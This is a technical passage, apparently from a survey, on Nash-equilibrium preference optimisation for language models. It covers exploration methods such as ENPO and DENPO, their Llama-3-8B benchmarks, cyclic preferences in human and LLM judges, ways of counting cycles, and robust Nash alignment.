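In the example from Nan and colleagues, suppose each response has its own feature. Then 1/C_min is about 268,000 if the reference model does the exploring, and 3 if the explorer picks evenly among the three responses. Avoiding the exponential factor therefore depends on the developer already having a policy that covers all the responses. Nan and colleagues list this result among those that still depend exponentially on 1/τ, but that is true only if C_min is exponentially small in 1/τ.

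Lee and colleagues argue that developers can approximate such a policy by querying several language models or by varying the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature to 2 in the three-response example would increase the probability of *a* from one in 268,000 to about one in 520. With real text, a temperature that high would also produce a lot of nonsense.

They also analysed a method that first pairs two exploratory responses, fits the preference function once, and then commits to the Nash policy of the fitted function. If a low-rank Θ describes the preferences, this method can have the better guarantee when there are many features and few labels.

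### ENPO: adding an explorer to INPO

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), by Nan and colleagues, keeps INPO's direct policy updates and searches for the rare responses without fitting a preference function or solving the fitted game. It makes three changes to INPO.

The first is the explorer. ENPO pairs a response from an earlier policy with one from a policy chosen because an alternative to the current policy could still disagree with it there. For an explorer π̃ and an alternative π, the score is

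[average over the current policy of log(π_t/π) − average over π̃ of log(π_t/π)]² / (λ + disagreement on past pairs).

The denominator adds up the squared differences between the two policies' log-odds on the stored pairs. ENPO picks the explorer and alternative that make the ratio largest. The ratio resembles the information ratio of Ye and colleagues, but uses policies instead of preference functions.

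In the three-response example, the past pairs all compare *b* with itself, so they can't rule out any alternative. If the alternative is the true Nash policy, the numerator is about 250 for an explorer that always answers *a* and zero for one that always answers *b*. ENPO would therefore try the rare responses almost immediately, provided its candidate policies include some that produce them.

The second change is a term in the policy's loss,

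−α Σ log π(y),

summed over responses that the previous policy has just produced. Lowering the loss means keeping those responses likely, so the term holds the new policy near the old one. XPO's bonus has the opposite sign and makes responses from the reference model less likely. Nan and colleagues call their term pessimistic and leave the search for new responses to the explorer.

The third change is extra labelling. The explorer's response isn't drawn from the current policy, so one label for the pair no longer estimates the right difference in win rates. ENPO compares every stored response with fresh draws from the current policy, and repeats this each round because the policy has changed. In the version with a guarantee, round t adds t pairs and compares each stored response with t fresh opponents. The store then holds t(t + 1) responses, so the round needs up to t²(t + 1) labels. That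 comes to about a million labels in round 100 and about 26 million over the first 100 rounds. INPO would use 5,050 labels over those 100 rounds for the same number of new pairs.

The guarantee has no exponential dependence on 1/τ, and regret grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds. But to halve the average gap, the bound requires four times as many rounds and therefore about 256 times as many labels. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to reduce the batch size.

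### BENPO: one well-chosen label per round

A second method, Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), goes back to fitting a preference function and solving the fitted game. It draws one response from the fitted Nash policy, then searches all possible responses for the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. The judge labels the pair, and the next round begins. BENPO thus chooses the second response after seeing the first, whereas Ye and colleagues choose a whole policy as the enhancer before drawing any responses.

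Nan and colleagues proved that the duality gaps over T rounds add up to at most about

d · log(T|𝒫|/δ)/τ,

where d is again the eluder coefficient, and |𝒫| and δ mean the same as in the bound of Ye and colleagues. The factor of 1/τ replaces greedy sampling's exp(1/τ).

The constants in the proof allow a rough comparison with that earlier bound. In the worked example, the earlier bound required nearly 15 million labels for one round to reach a gap of 0.2. With the same inputs and τ = 0.02, BENPO's bound guarantees an average gap of 0.2 after about 2.6 million labels. This advantage disappears when τ is about 0.004, because only BENPO's bound gets worse as τ shrinks.

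| Method | Pair | Growth of regret | Dependence on τ | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancer (Ye and colleagues) | Fitted Nash policy and most uncertain policy | √T | Not exponential | A solver for the fitted game and a search over policies |
| Greedy sampling | Fitted Nash policy and reference model | log T | exp(1/τ) or worse | A solver for the fitted game |
| Greedy policy with a covering explorer | Fitted Nash policy and covering policy | (log T)² | 1/τ | The solver and a policy that covers all features |
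| ENPO | Earlier policy and explorer | √T | A power of 1/τ | A search over policies and about t³ labels in round t |
| BENPO | Fitted Nash policy and most uncertain response | log T | 1/τ | The solver and a search over responses |

Every method in the table needs at least one step that nobody can carry out exactly for a language model.

### DENPO: the explorer becomes an extrapolation

Direct ENPO (DENPO) is the version that Nan and colleagues ran on a language model. It keeps the pessimistic term and trains a second model as the explorer. A DPO loss anchored to the previous policy trains the explorer to prefer, in each stored pair, the response whose log-probability rose more in the latest policy update.

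If s is the strength of the anchor, the ideal explorer is proportional to

π_{t−1}(y) · [π_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y)]^(1/s).

This is the current policy when s = 1, and it moves beyond the current policy in the direction of the last update when s is below 1. The practical explorer is therefore no longer chosen for uncertainty but extrapolated from recent training, much as ONPO predicts its next opponent.

This weakens the link to the theory. In the three-response example that motivated ENPO, DENPO would start with pairs of *b* and *b*. The pessimistic term would raise the probability of *b*, and the explorer would follow that change. DENPO would then be no better than INPO at finding *a*.

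### The Llama-3-8B test

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts with DENPO, INPO and XPO. They tried four step sizes η for DENPO and INPO. They set τ to 0.0025 for the two smallest step sizes and halved it each time η doubled after that, so the last two rows below also have a weaker reference penalty.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and win rates on Arena-Hard. Each figure for a trained model is an average over three training runs.

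| Step size η | INPO, AlpacaEval | DENPO, AlpacaEval | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 (default) | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 267 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 533 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 1,067 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

The starting model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval and 36.4% on Arena-Hard, and XPO scored 40.8% and 45.3%.

DENPO clearly tolerates large steps better than INPO. At the largest step size, DENPO gets its best results, while INPO falls below the starting model. At the default step size, DENPO does not beat INPO. It is less clear whether DENPO's best setting beats INPO's best. DENPO leads by 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it leads by 2.1 points, but its runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the AlpacaEval lead is 4.6 points, well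 outside the variation between runs.

INPO did best at the smallest step in the sweep and DENPO at the largest, so either might do better outside the tested range. Picking each method's best setting on the same benchmarks used to compare them also inflates both methods' scores.

The results don't show that exploration caused the difference. DENPO adds the pessimistic term and the explorer together, and Nan and colleagues report no version with only one. The training targets differ too. For every pair, INPO's target is a rise of η/2 in the preferred response's log-odds, subject to its anchors, and η/2 is over 500 at the largest step. DENPO compares both responses with the same four opponents, and its target is zero whenever an opponent beats both or loses to both. DENPO's milder targets may explain much of the stability.

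XPO and INPO both sampled more candidates than DENPO before choosing training pairs, but DENPO trains two models per round. A round took 7.2 GPU-hours for INPO, 12.5 for XPO and 15.9 for DENPO. Nan and colleagues therefore also compared checkpoints that had used similar amounts of compute, with one training run per method and INPO continued for six rounds.

| Checkpoint | GPU-hours | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
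|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, round 3 | 37.7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| DENPO, round 2 | 31.3 | 45.8% | 52.2% |
| INPO, round 6 | 45.9 | 37.8% | 33.8% |
| INPO, best earlier checkpoint | under 45.9 | 45.2% | 51.8% |
| DENPO, round 3 | 47.9 | 46.5% | 54.0% |

DENPO scores 8.6 points higher than INPO's sixth round on AlpacaEval and 20.2 points higher on Arena-Hard, but only 1.2 and 2.2 points higher than INPO's best earlier checkpoint. INPO got worse with further training, so stopping it at that checkpoint would remove most of DENPO's apparent advantage at equal resources.

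DENPO also used fewer comparisons. After two rounds it had used 320,000 and scored 46.9% on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs. INPO had used 600,000 after three rounds and scored 45.8%. These figures are the test's closest measure of learning per label, but the labels came from a reward model that scores each response separately. It has to score a response only once to settle all of that response's comparisons, so the counts overstate the labelling work, whereas people or a pairwise judge would have to make each comparison.

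Labels from such a reward model can't form a cycle, so the experiment didn't test how well INPO and DENPO work when preferences are cyclic, or whether exploring helps find such preferences.

INPO's results also show that ordinary training is far from the worst case. At τ = 0.0025, e^(1/(4τ)) is e^100, yet INPO gained 17 points on AlpacaEval from self-play pairs alone. An instruction-tuned model evidently produces enough good responses to chat prompts to learn from them through self-play. Exploration helped more clearly in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which excluded problems the starting model could easily solve.

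### A small average error can hide a large mistake

Coverage matters even if the developer never trains the policy. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies Nash learning when the model answers a prompt. Its *Best-of-Nash* method draws N responses from a base model, uses a preference model to compare every pair, computes the Nash mix of those N responses, and draws the final answer from that mix. The target is the Nash policy without a KL penalty.

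They proved that the duality gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the base model and C measures *coverage*. If the list of responses is finite, C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. The bound requires at least 4C · log(2/ε) samples. They also constructed cases in which no method can do better than about 0.35εC, so the bound can be improved by at most a constant factor.

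Suppose the base model gives A, B and C in the running example one third each, and the preference model predicts that C beats A 45% of the time when the true rate is 60%. This 15-point error affects two of the nine ordered pairs, so ε is 0.071. Best-of-Nash then always answers A, which has a true duality gap of 0.2. The upper bound on this gap is 0.64, and it requires about 40 samples.

If the base model instead gives A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, the same mistake affects only 2% of its pairs, and ε falls to 0.021. The preference model looks more than three times as accurate, but the resulting policy still always answers A and has a gap of 0.2. The coefficient C rises from 3 to 100, which makes the bound 6.3, too large to be informative because a gap can't exceed 1. A developer who checks a preference model only on self-play pairs can miss an error that determines the Nash policy.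 An exploit–explore pair of A and C would test for that error directly.

Poor coverage does less harm when a model learns from scores than from general preferences. Hosseini and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier one for reward models, in which the loss grows with the square root of coverage and only the good policy needs to be covered. With general preferences, the loss grows in direct proportion to coverage, and every possible rival must be covered too.

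In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the selected answer with one from the dataset. The win rate, counting draws as half, rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on Reddit summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Each dataset contributed only 100 prompts, so the gain on summaries, the smallest of the three, is the least certain. Comparing every pair of responses takes 2,016 judgements per prompt.

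All of these gains came from choosing better among responses the base model could already produce. Hosseini and colleagues note that their method can't recover a good response if the base model almost never gives one, and that fine-tuning is still necessary in that case. But fine-tuning on self-play pairs may not find one either, as the three-response example shows.

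## Testing whether the trained model holds up when preferences are cyclic

Developers decide separately where the responses come from and what training does with the labels. Self-play methods seem robust when preferences are cyclic because they aim for a model that no rival beats on average, but that claim mixes the two decisions. A developer can combine them in four ways, and Nan and colleagues discuss a method of each kind.

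| | A single score per response | A general preference function |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play pairs | Online DPO: ranks the responses the policy already gives | INPO: can settle on a mixture of the responses the policy already gives |
| Exploit–explore pairs | XPO: finds rare responses and ranks them | ENPO: can find rare responses and include them in a mixture |

The choice of column determines whether a cycle can affect the final policy, while the row determines which cycles reach the judge.

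The column covers both the judge and the loss. When the judge is a reward model, even INPO and ENPO are trained on data with no cyclic preferences.

Online DPO doesn't fit the table neatly. It uses a Bradley–Terry loss, but with a pairwise judge it can still settle on a mixture of responses. Its labels always measure how responses do against the current policy. XPO uses almost the same loss, but its labels stop measuring this because XPO keeps old pairs and draws half its responses from the reference model.

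The deciding factor is whether training scores each response by its win rate against the current policy. Self-play pairs need only one label each for this, while exploit–explore pairs need a fitted preference function or extra comparisons, so self-play is at least harder to misuse.

Even if exact self-play updates eventually find every cycle, a model that learns from samples may take a long time to find one. Suppose the policy almost always answers A, and C, which beats A 60% of the time, has a probability of one in a million. Without a reference penalty, each exact update raises the log-odds of C over A by 0.1η, so at η = 1 C reaches 10% after about 116 updates. A model learning from samples would need about a million responses to produce C even once. Learning from similar responses might make C appear sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

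The closest experimental comparison, DENPO against INPO, can't settle the question because a reward model supplied the labels.

### How often people's preferences form cycles

Ye and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky asked people to choose between gambles that differed in odds and payoff. Some chose the larger payoff when the odds were close and the better odds when they were far apart, so their preferences formed cycles.

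Later researchers have questioned how many such cycles are real. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but chooses a little inconsistently, will sometimes produce a cycle by accident. One standard test therefore uses repeated choices. If a person picks A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, they should also pick A over C more than half the time. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) comment on a brain study by Kalenscher and colleagues and object that its index of intransitivity was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the study's participants using this test and another that treats each choice as coming from one of several consistent rankings.

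*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports an experiment in which people compared each pair of five items 15 times in each of three categories: art, brands and gambles. Most people's choices fitted a probabilistic model of transitive preferences. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites an analysis by Regenwetter and colleagues that found relatively few violations of transitivity in human and animal data.

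These experiments used simple options, and paragraphs differ in many more ways. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites an argument by Butler and Pogrebna that transitivity must hold if each option has a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. Reward models rely on that assumption, but readers' judgments may not fit it. For example, readers might notice that an answer lacks a caveat only when the other answer includes it.

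Pooled preferences are a more likely source of cycles, but the evidence for this is also limited. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 beat each of the other selected models more than half the time, though the votes violated stricter conditions on how consistent preferences should be. However, these votes compare whole models, and averaging over many prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts.

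Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of noisy rankings to pooled human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. They found that the votes behaved like a mixture of about 2.6 equally common rankings. This figure doesn't show whether the majority's preferences are cyclic. Three rankings held by 60%, 20% and 20% of voters give about 2.6, and if each voter follows one ranking strictly, the largest group decides every pair, so there is no cycle. Shares of 45%, 45% and 10% give about the same figure but allow a cycle.

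### How often language-model judges produce cycles

Researchers have measured cycles directly in language-model judges. The table gives the share of response triples in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Judge | Task | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Following instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Following instructions | 20.9–22.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Coherence of summaries | 0.8% |
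| GPT-4o-mini | Coherence of summaries | 1.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Coherence of summaries | 2.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Coherence of summaries | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers to questions | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers to questions | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Long answers to questions | 15.3% |

The instruction figures come from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), the summary figures from *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), and the long-answer figures from *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026). A judge that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to that rate. All these judges are much weaker than current models, so today's rates may be lower.

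Gupta and Kumar stress that between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle, even though few triples were cyclic overall. They compared eight summaries per document, which makes 56 triples. If cycles fell independently at Llama's rate of 0.8% of triples, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the observed 33%. Mistral's cycles were more concentrated in particular documents. At its rate of 4.1%, independent cycles would have appeared in about 90% of documents, but only half had any, and a single document had 17 of the 20 cycles possible among eight summaries.

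Many of these cycles look like mistakes. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found the most cycles when the three models were close in quality, where errors are easiest to make. They found none among the overall win rates of 20 models once the judge had seen each pair in both orders. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between judges' estimated reliability and how free their preferences were of cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that Llama 4's choices on one set of moral dilemmas fitted a consistent ranking, but became cyclic when the two situations in each pair swapped places.

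Random error and response order don't explain all of the inconsistency, though. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on jokes, Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Even with the prompt and the order fixed, they found more inconsistency than a single noisy ranking could explain. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

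The test is stricter than a test for cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, it requires A to beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C only 70% of the time, the preferences fail the test even though they don't form a cycle.

They suggest that a model holds several consistent rankings at once, reflecting the different values of the people who wrote its training data. This is plausible for moral dilemmas but less so for city populations, which have only one correct ranking. Yet their method found the equivalent of nearly five rankings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about populations, more than in its answers to the dilemmas. Several rankings can therefore come from different kinds of mistakes, as well as from different values.

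*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that asking a judge to reason before comparing two responses made it more accurate but also produced more cycles, so a judge with fewer cycles isn't always better. Judges that scored each response separately had almost no cycles.

### Better accuracy does not prove that preferences are cyclic

Ye and colleagues trained a pairwise preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same data, then tested both on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known.

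| Model | Type of judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Score | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2B | Pairwise | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Score | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Pairwise | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The pairwise judge has a large lead on reasoning, even though Ye and colleagues had tuned the training recipe mainly for the reward model. Cyclic preferences can't explain this lead, because a cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt and each test item has only two. A perfect reward model could get every item right by scoring the better response higher.

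Reasoning questions also usually have a correct answer, so preferences among their answers are unlikely to be cyclic. The pairwise judge may do better because it receives both solutions together and can pick out the step where they differ. Ye and colleagues suggest that it generalises better, since the training data contained little mathematics or code.

They also argue that reward models' typical accuracy on human preferences, about 70%, shows how hard it is to fit those preferences with a score. But people disagree, which limits how accurate any judge can be. In Jahan and colleagues' tests on human choices between long answers, the pairwise judges reached only 68% to 69%, and a simple scoring formula with nine features reached 68%.

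### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built a judge with a separate part for each kind of preference. Its log-odds that y beats y′ are

r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′).

The first two terms are ordinary scores. The last term, c, can represent a cycle. In theory it averages to zero over all opponents, so it can't make a response better or worse overall. In the running example, c would be 0.88 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is equivalent to a 71% win rate. The scores would put A slightly ahead of C and B.

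The cyclic term comes from the *General Preference Model* (GPM), which represents each response as a vector. Huang and colleagues proved that for any fixed vector length, there are some cycles that GPM can't represent together with a response that beats every member. The separate score r(y) solves this, because a high enough score outweighs any cyclic term.

They tested this on synthetic preferences with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Their model learned both parts faster than GPM and ended up more accurate. The cycles were artificial, as in the earlier GPM work. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes making cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. Success on such data shows that a judge can represent cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

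On RewardBench 2, which asks a judge to pick the best of four answers, the combined model's gains were small. With Gemma-2B, it scored 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for GPM and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 71.0%, and the other two each scored 70.1%. Huang and colleagues point to its lead on questions with several equally good answers, but with Llama it scored 74.5% against 73.5% on these, a difference of one prompt out of 102. Removing a component that the design was said to need raised the average score of one Llama version by 0.6 points, so differences of this size may be chance.

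The ranking and the cyclic term also weren't fully separated. The vectors' average was (0.13, −0.51) instead of zero, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may have captured part of the ranking.

They then trained policies with SPPO and with their own variant, which emphasises the ranking early in training. In round t, the variant multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic term has no weight in the first round and only 42% of its normal weight in the third. With the Gemma judge, this variant reached 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for SPPO with a Bradley–Terry judge. The variant gives cycles less weight than ordinary SPPO does with the same judge, so giving cycles more weight can't explain its advantage over that version.

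### Counting cyclic triples

A developer can check for cycles before choosing a training method. The test takes K responses to a prompt and asks the judge to compare every pair. If w is the number of wins for each response, then

cyclic triples = K(K−1)(K−2)/6 − Σ w(w−1)/2.

The first term counts all the triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with w wins beats both others in w(w−1)/2 triples, so the sum counts the triples without cycles.

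Five responses, for example, form ten triples. If the responses win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, the sum is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7, which leaves three cyclic triples. Coin tosses would produce 2.5 on average, so little can be concluded from one such result. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend the *coefficient of consistency*, an older statistic that equals 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the maximum possible. That maximum is K(K² − 1)/24 for odd K and K(K² − 4)/24 for even K. Five responses allow at most five cyclic triples, so the coefficient here is 0.4.

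If comparing every pair is impractical, the developer can compare a random sample of pairs and count cycles only in triples where all three comparisons are available. Pokharel and colleagues show that this gives an unbiased estimate of the rate of cycles.

Noisy labels produce cycles even when the underlying preferences follow a ranking. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A then beats C 84% of the time, and collecting one label for each of the three pairs gives a cycle about 15% of the time.

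Pokharel and colleagues argue that real judges depart from this model. In their simulated rankings, the share of cyclic triples fell as the number of items grew, but in their tests on housing and emergency-room cases it stayed roughly constant. But they varied the number of items by taking random subsets of the same cases. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full set, so the expected share would stay constant for any judge.

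The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model with independent labels, A → B → C → A is exactly as likely as the reverse. In the running example, the first direction appears 33.6% of the time and the reverse only 2.4%. The developer can test for this asymmetry by collecting repeated labels on the same three pairs and multiplying the odds around the cycle. The product should be 1 under the Bradley–Terry model, but it is 14 in the running example. A product far from 1 rules out a single Bradley–Terry score, but it doesn't establish a majority cycle, which also requires all three preferences to exceed 50%.

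A developer could start with five responses to each of a few hundred prompts and show each pair in both orders, which takes 20 judgements per prompt. Repeated labels, preferably from people, are then worth collecting only for triples that still look cyclic. Some responses should come from other models, because a test that uses only the trained policy's responses can't find cycles involving responses the policy rarely gives.

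### Training a rival

The Nash policy's guarantee applies to every possible rival, so a direct test is to freeze the finished model and train another model to beat it. Because the opponent is fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the win rate against the frozen model as the reward. None of the language-model experiments described above included this test.

If the rival wins a share v of comparisons, the finished model's duality gap, calculated without the penalty, is at least 2v − 1, so a 56% win rate means a gap of at least 0.12. A rival that wins only half the time is much weaker evidence that the gap is small, because it may have trained badly or missed the responses that would have won. The evidence is stronger if several rivals trained from different starting models, some with an exploratory bonus, also fail to win more than half the time. With 1,000 independent comparisons,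 the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 52% win rate could easily be chance.

If the developer trained with a KL penalty, the fair measure is the rival's payoff J, which includes that penalty. Even the exact Nash policy for τ = 0.1 in the running example loses to some rivals when they are compared on win rate alone.

A rival may beat the finished model because preferences are cyclic or because the finished model needs more training. In the second case, the rival should also beat the models that the finished model beats. If it loses to some of them, the policies form a cycle, and triple counts on individual prompts can show whether the responses do too. The rival may also have learned to exploit the judge, for example by writing longer answers. A different judge or a sample of human comparisons can check for that.

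### What the Nash policy guarantees

Without a penalty, the Nash policy always gives the response that beats every other response, if one exists. Voting theorists call such a response a *Condorcet winner*, and they call a method that always gives it *Condorcet consistent*.

Liu and colleagues, who proved this, also proved that when there is no overall winner, the Nash policy is *Smith consistent*, meaning it gives only responses from the *Smith set*. This set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside the group. If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle and all three beat D, the Smith set is A, B and C, so the Nash policy never answers D.

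In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked how much these guarantees depend on using the exact win rate as the payoff. They replaced each preference p with a payoff Ψ(p) and assumed no ties. The game is Condorcet consistent if and only if Ψ(p) is at least Ψ(½) when p is above ½ and less than Ψ(½) when p is below ½. For continuous payoffs, Smith consistency also requires Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(½), which keeps the game symmetric.

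Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage when judges are imperfect. If a judge gets the size of every majority wrong but the direction right, the Nash policy still picks the Condorcet winner. But when a preference is near 50%, an error can reverse the majority, as with the earlier judge that put C's chance of beating A at 45%.

In a cycle, errors in the size of a majority also matter. If a judge reports every majority as unanimous, the Nash policy for the running example becomes an even mix. This mix still contains only responses from the Smith set, but a rival that always answers A beats it 56.7% of the time. Using log-odds as the payoff changes the mix much less, from 33%, 17% and 50% to 32%, 15% and 53%.

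The KL penalty weakens both guarantees. Suppose one of two responses wins 60% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the Nash condition multiplies the winner's odds under the reference model by e. The Nash policy then gives the winner 73% of the time if the reference model gives both responses equally often, but only 2.7% of the time if the reference model gives the winner 1% of the time. A method can therefore find the exact Nash policy and still rarely give the response that most people prefer.

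### Majorities, minorities and the order of responses

The Nash policy mixes responses when the majority's preferences form a cycle, but it isn't designed to represent minorities. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses, the unpenalised Nash policy always gives that response, whereas a *preference-matching* policy would give it 80% of the time. Shi and colleagues proved that no smooth, learnable choice of Ψ can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

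Their result is about games without a KL penalty. With τ = 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, ordinary RLHF produces the 80–20 split, and so does online DPO, although its fixed point is different. This is not a practical solution because a language model never starts by giving every possible paragraph equal probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes *population-proportional alignment*, which is a different goal from being unbeaten.

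All these guarantees assume that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1. A judge that favours whichever response comes first breaks this rule. If it adds 10 points to the first response's chance, whichever of two identical responses comes first gets 60%, so the probabilities from the two orders sum to 120%. Averaging the judge's answers over both orders restores the sum to 1. Xu and colleagues found that for stronger judges this works better than choosing one order at random. Averaging doesn't remove every cycle, and it can't correct a bias toward long answers, which is the same in both orders.

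### Planning for a judge that may be wrong

In October 2026, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, proposed training against a range of plausible preferences instead of a single estimate. Their policy maximises its payoff against the worst combination of a rival and a preference function:

maximum over π of the minimum over ν and P of J(π, ν; P).

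Here ν is the rival, and P can be any preference function close enough to the estimated one. To measure closeness, Ahmed and colleagues sum a KL divergence over every pair of responses and require the total to stay below a limit ρ. The adversary can spread its changes over many pairs or concentrate them all on one.

For the judge that puts C's chance of beating A at 45%, a ρ of about 0.045 is just large enough to include the true figure of 60%. Without a reference penalty, the ordinary Nash policy for this judge always answers A, which guarantees a win rate of only 40% across the range that ρ allows. Answering A two-thirds of the time and C one-third guarantees about 43%. The robust approach reduces the damage a cycle would do, though it doesn't detect the cycle.

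If ρ is large enough to include the true preferences, the policy's actual payoff is at least the best possible worst-case payoff. This guarantee doesn't cover preferences outside the range, and a large ρ makes the policy more cautious. Exploit–explore pairs of A and C would reduce the uncertainty.

Finding the worst case is computationally hard, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximate game with four players: the policy, its rival, the preference function, and a variable that penalizes departures from the estimate. Apart from a small technical adjustment, the game's value never exceeds the original problem's, and the average policy approaches the solution at a rate of 1/√T. Under their general conditions, the best available bound on the approximation error is ρ/(4τ). With ρ = 0.045, the bound is 0.11 at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 0.01 it is 1.1, which is too large to be useful for a win rate.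 An additional condition removes the error.

In small games where Ahmed and colleagues could calculate the worst case, the robust policy did better than Nash-MD on every prompt. It also beat Nash-MD at choosing among continuations of film reviews under most altered versions of the preferences. On summaries of Reddit posts, outside language-model judges preferred it in five of six configurations. The researchers note that these experiments illustrate the method but don't verify its guarantees.
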